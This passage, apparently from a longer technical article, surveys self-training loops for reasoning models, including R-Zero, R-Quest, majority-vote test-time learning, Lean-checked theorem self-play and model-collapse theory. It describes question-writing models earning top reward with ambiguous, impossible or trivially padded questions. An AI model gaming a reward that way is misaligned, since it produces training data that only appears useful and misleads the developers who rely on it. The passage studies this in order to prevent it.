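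Huang and colleagues justify the formula by showing that the amount a model can still learn from a problem has a lower bound proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = ½. Here *p* is the model's chance of being right. But R-Zero has no correct answers to compare with, so it uses the share of the model's answers that match the most frequent one. The two are equal only if the most frequent answer is correct.

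A question can split the vote because it is hard or because it is ambiguous. For example, four people can sit around a table in 6 ways if only their order matters and in 24 ways if the chairs are numbered. If a question doesn't specify which, and the Solver gives each answer half of the time, the Challenger earns the full reward of 1. It earns only 0.2 for a sound question that the Solver gets right nine times out of ten. The impossible tank problem would also earn a high reward. If 45% of the Solver's answers are 66.7 minutes and no other answer is as common, the reward is 0.9, and the question will probably pass the filter with the wrong label.

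Huang and colleagues argue that very low agreement often signals a badly posed question, so they expect the filter to remove many ambiguous ones. The filter works when the answers to such a question vary widely, but not when the question has two or three tempting answers. Its upper limit also discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, although these usually have the most reliable labels.

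### Better scores with worse labels

The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's scores, averaged over seven mathematics tests. The last two columns show how often the labels matched a stronger model's answers.

| Round | Average score | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
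| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

The score rose for three rounds while the labels got worse, then fell in the fourth. The labels got worse partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. GPT-4o probably also made more mistakes on the harder questions, so its figures are only approximate. The figures also do not show how many questions were ill-posed, because GPT-4o answered every question, including any that had no correct answer.

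Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later fall in scores, and suggest that a loss of variety or a build-up of the model's own biases may matter more. A 0.6-billion-parameter model scored best after one round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were right. This comparison rules out a single level of label accuracy at which every model starts to decline, but wrong labels could still be the main cause, because a small model might be more sensitive to them.

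Results were worse when the same model both wrote the questions and labeled the answers. Its labels were right 63% of the time in the first round and 33% in the third, and its scores fell from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Questions that stop making sense

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the questions instead of the labels. The team, which included two people who had worked on R-Zero, reran it on Qwen3-4B-Base and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first to 39.5% in the fifth.

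Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.6% were valid. These figures imply that the filter kept invalid questions about 1.7 times as often as valid ones. This is probably because the Solver gives consistent answers to many valid questions, which the filter discards as too easy, while its answers to ambiguous or contradictory questions vary. Still, when Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the average score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

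For a later experiment, Li and colleagues sorted 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets by type:

| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.5% |

To test whether invalid questions harm the Solver, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid. One version left them unchanged, and the other used repairs by GPT-5.6-Sol that changed their difficulty as little as possible. The two models scored about the same at first, but the final average was 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the originals, barely above the untrained model's 46.17.

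This is the most direct evidence that ill-posed questions contribute to the decline, but it does not fully separate the effect of faulty questions from that of faulty labels, because repairing an ill-posed question also makes a correct label possible.

The questions also became repetitive. The five most common kinds of exercise made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's penalty for repetition missed much of this because it groups questions by wording. It split the most common kind of exercise in the fifth round into 22 clusters, and because the penalty depends on cluster size, the penalty on each question was small.

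### Teaching the Solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, first trains the Solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is faulty. The training set contains questions that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, 802 as valid and 1,141 as invalid. The Solver earns 1 point for answering a valid question correctly or rejecting an invalid one, loses half a point for rejecting a valid one, and gets 0 for any other mistake.

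The loop then runs much as before, with two extra checks on each new question. First, the Solver examines the question nine times, and the Challenger gets a negative reward if more than half of the responses label it invalid. Second, an unchanged copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the same batch, and the reward is 0 if any of them is the same kind of exercise. If a share *q* of the batch is of that kind, the question's chance of passing this check is about (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43% when *q* is 10% and 6% when *q* is 30%.

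A question that passes both checks receives a reward equal to the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, where *s* is the level of agreement among ten fresh answers. This reward still peaks when *s* is 0.5, so an ambiguous question can receive the maximum if the Solver fails to recognize it as ambiguous.

Over ten rounds, the two systems developed very differently:

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score in mathematics | 49.10 (round 3) | 51.92 (round 10) |
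| Score in round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Majority answers right on valid questions, round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |

R-Zero ended more than 11 points below the untrained model. Its share of valid questions had recovered somewhat since the fifth round, but its majority answers to valid questions were almost never right. (Missing answers and cases that the judge could not settle received no credit.) R-Quest's scores also collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but they declined only slightly without the novelty check and stayed above the untrained model's.

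R-Quest reached its best score when nearly half of its majority answers to valid questions were wrong. So a training loop can tolerate many wrong labels for at least ten rounds if the questions make sense and vary enough.

The validity check is rough. In a test on 297 other questions, the Solver from the tenth round rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its overall score implies that it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. Discarding valid questions does little harm because the generator can easily produce more.

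R-Quest is also not a fully closed loop, because the Solver learns to judge validity from GPT-5.6-Sol, whose labelled examples make up 10% of the training data in every round. The same model judged whether the new questions were valid, which may favor a system trained on its labels. It did not produce the mathematics scores, which depend on reference answers.

### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

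Training on a well-posed question can still reinforce an error if the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Liao and colleagues describe this in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model trains on test questions using its own majority votes as labels. If the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more frequent, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

Suppose each update multiplies the weight of the rewarded answer by 1.5 relative to all others. If the model initially gives the wrong answer to the tank problem 45% of the time and the right one 35%, the shares change as follows.

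| Updates | "66.7 minutes" | "Never" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 3 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 5 | 86% | 9% | 5% |

After five updates, R-Zero's filter would usually discard the question as too easy. The mistake would then be gone from the training data, but the model would still make it. A filter that required high agreement would instead accept the wrong label, as the model's answers agreed on it more and more.

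Training on majority votes also strengthens right answers when they are the most common, so it often helps. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 73.0%. But the share of questions where the majority answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, training on majority votes lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%.

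The extra votes that Liao and colleagues give to answers confirmed by a program can break this loop. If each verified answer counts five times, a less common answer can win. Suppose 29 of 64 answers are wrong in the same way and 22 are right. If 4 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones pass the check, the wrong answer gets 25 + 4 × 5 = 45 votes and the right one gets 12 + 10 × 5 = 62. In their tests, the extra weight changed the label on 5% to 13% of questions, depending on the test.

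Such votes raised accuracy on the puzzles to 78.5%. To check each puzzle solution, a model translated it into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 tested whether they were consistent. The checks on mathematics were less reliable. A small model turned each solution into code, and the results were right only about three-quarters of the time. Counting only verified answers therefore worked less well than giving them extra weight. With an even weaker checking model, the labels became less stable than those from a plain vote.

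### Self-play with a proof checker

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. With formal proofs, a training loop can always have such evidence, because Lean checks every proof that earns a reward.

In the system by Bailey and colleagues, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tries to prove 3,323 theorems. A second copy writes an easier, related theorem for each one still unproved. If a share *s* of the first copy's attempts to prove the new theorem succeed, the second copy's reward is 1 − *s*, except that the reward is 0 if *s* is 0 or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A third copy, the Guide, scores the theorem's relevance and clarity, and this score multiplies the reward.

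The main difference from R-Zero is the rule for *s* = 0. A false theorem has no valid proof, so it gets no reward, whereas R-Zero gives its highest reward to any question that divides the Solver's answers evenly. Contradictory assumptions can still make a theorem trivial to prove, but then most attempts should succeed and the reward should be small.

The loop kept improving for about 200 rounds. The small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved.

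Checking proofs in Lean did not keep the new theorems useful, however. Without the Guide, the second copy wrote more and more of the "or" statements described earlier, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The first copy then had more provable theorems to train on but proved fewer of the original ones. By extrapolation, it would eventually prove 65.5% of the original theorems without the Guide and 67.1% with it, a gap only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the estimates.

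A fixed problem-writer avoided this drift but did worse than either version, because the prover soon learned all it could from that writer's problems. A problem-writer with no Guide and no access to the unproved theorems did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

For programs, running the code can provide the outside check. Absolute Zero, a system by Zhao and colleagues, runs code to validate both its tasks and its solutions. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score to 46.4, while R-Zero raised it to 49.9. An outside check therefore does not guarantee faster progress over a few rounds, and R-Zero's weakness appeared only when the loop ran longer.

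### Model collapse and the value of real data

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models, in work first posted in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2024. According to later papers that summarise the finding, such models lose the rare parts of the original data first. Rare items are the most likely to be missed in sampling. For example, a method that appears in 1% of solutions has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never use the method, so the method cannot reappear in later rounds.

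R-Zero's shrinking range of exercises resembles this loss but has a partly different cause. Besides copying its earlier output, R-Zero rewards certain questions and answers, which can make a common mistake more common even with unlimited samples.

Keeping the older data helps limit the error. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest case, estimating an average from samples. Suppose the first sample is real, and each later one is the same size but comes from a model whose mean is the latest estimate. The table shows the variance of the error for four ways of making the estimate, as a multiple of the variance from one real sample. The first row follows from adding one sampling error per round.

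| Data | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic sample | 10 | Grows without limit |
| All samples, weighted equally | 1.55 | π²/6, or about 1.64 |
| Only the first, real sample | 1 | 1 |
| Ten real samples, for comparison | 0.1 | Approaches 0 |

Accumulating data therefore stops the error from growing without limit, but in this case the estimate is still worse than it would be without the synthetic samples. If each new sample mixes real and synthetic data, the error approaches zero. It falls at the normal rate as long as no more than half of the new data is synthetic, and more slowly above that. At 75% synthetic, for example, reducing the variance to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds, rather than 10 times as many.

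### When minimising errors is not enough

Learning to label examples can go worse than estimating an average. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard approach, chooses the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Amin and colleagues prove that with this approach the error can stop falling if more than half of the new labels come from the previous model.

The proof uses a rare kind of example. If one kind makes up 1 in *n* examples and the first training set has *n* examples, there is about a 37% chance that the set contains none of them. If it contains none, the model must guess the label and may guess wrong. In each later round, a new example of this kind gets the model's wrong label with probability *α* and the true label with probability 1 − *α*. The model keeps making the mistake as long as wrong labels outnumber true ones.

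The wrong labels' lead is a random walk that goes up by one with probability *α* and down by one otherwise. By a standard result, when *α* is above ½, the chance that the lead rises at the first step and never returns to zero is 2*α* − 1. The mistake becomes permanent in this way 20% of the time at *α* = 0.6 and 50% of the time at *α* = 0.75, however much data later rounds add.

Other algorithms avoid the problem. One occasionally releases a model that answers at random. In the round after each such release, the model's labels are right half the time, so most labels in that round are true. The learner trains only on data from these rounds, and its error shrinks as they accumulate. A more efficient algorithm compares each new label with the previous model's answer. If they differ, the label must be true, because the previous model cannot have produced it.

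Both methods assume that every outside label is correct and that each question has only two possible answers, so they would need to be adapted for mathematics data. Their error bounds also have 1 − *α* in the denominator, so they give no guarantee when *α* is 1, as in R-Zero, where every label comes from the model.

### When an imperfect check prevents decline

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses what a fallible checker can achieve. In its model, the true labels, the generator's labels and the checker's labels each split examples into two classes along a straight boundary. The smaller the angle between two boundaries, the more often their labels agree. The checker keeps an example only if its own label matches the generator's, so this test would remove nothing if both had the same boundary. The checker can also select examples by difficulty.

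Dohmatob and colleagues prove that filtering can keep training stable where training on a model's own unfiltered output breaks down. With plenty of data and an excellent checker, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the generator is strong and the easiest if it is weak. R-Zero discards its easiest questions, and its labels for the harder ones become less and less reliable. Dohmatob and colleagues also confirmed predictions of the theory on images, but the theory's linear boundary is a very simple stand-in for a language model that writes proofs.

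The filtering formula from the discussion of verifiers gives a rough idea of how good the filter must be. Suppose that, without a filter, the ratio of wrong to right pairs would double each round as the problems got harder. A filter that keeps wrong pairs a third as often as right ones would cut the ratio by a third each round. One that keeps them half as often would hold it steady. R-Zero's filter kept invalid questions 1.7 times as often as valid ones, so a filter like it would more than triple the ratio. A real student model does not reproduce its data's error rate so exactly, but a weak filter that is good enough for one round could clearly be inadequate over ten.

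### Synthetic text without a label

A developer can fall into such a loop by accident, when generated text spreads and ends up unlabeled in later corpora. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue that any large collection of web text probably contains an unknown share of generated text. They cite earlier work in which programming models got worse when they trained repeatedly on their own output. They also cite work in which text stayed fluent long after its factual accuracy had begun to fall, so a developer who checks only fluency could miss the decline.

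The tool SynthSentry estimates how much of a corpus is synthetic, using only the corpus itself. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences occur and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text known to be human-written.

In a small test, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of synthetic text, but a measure based on vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. The synthetic text consisted of repetitive handwritten templates, which are much easier to detect than the output of a good model. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. A more careful calibration lowered this to about 4%.

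Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70% synthetic and trained a small model on it. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts without any filtering, so filtering could do little to improve recall. When the tool removed 75% of the corpus, it deleted some of the facts too, and recall fell to five or six. The researchers have not yet tested the tool on text from models trained on earlier models' output.

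Such a tool also doesn't check whether the solution in a synthetic pair is correct, which matters most. It looks for signs that a model wrote the text, and a correct generated solution has the same signs as a wrong one. It would pass a wrong solution if a person had written it.
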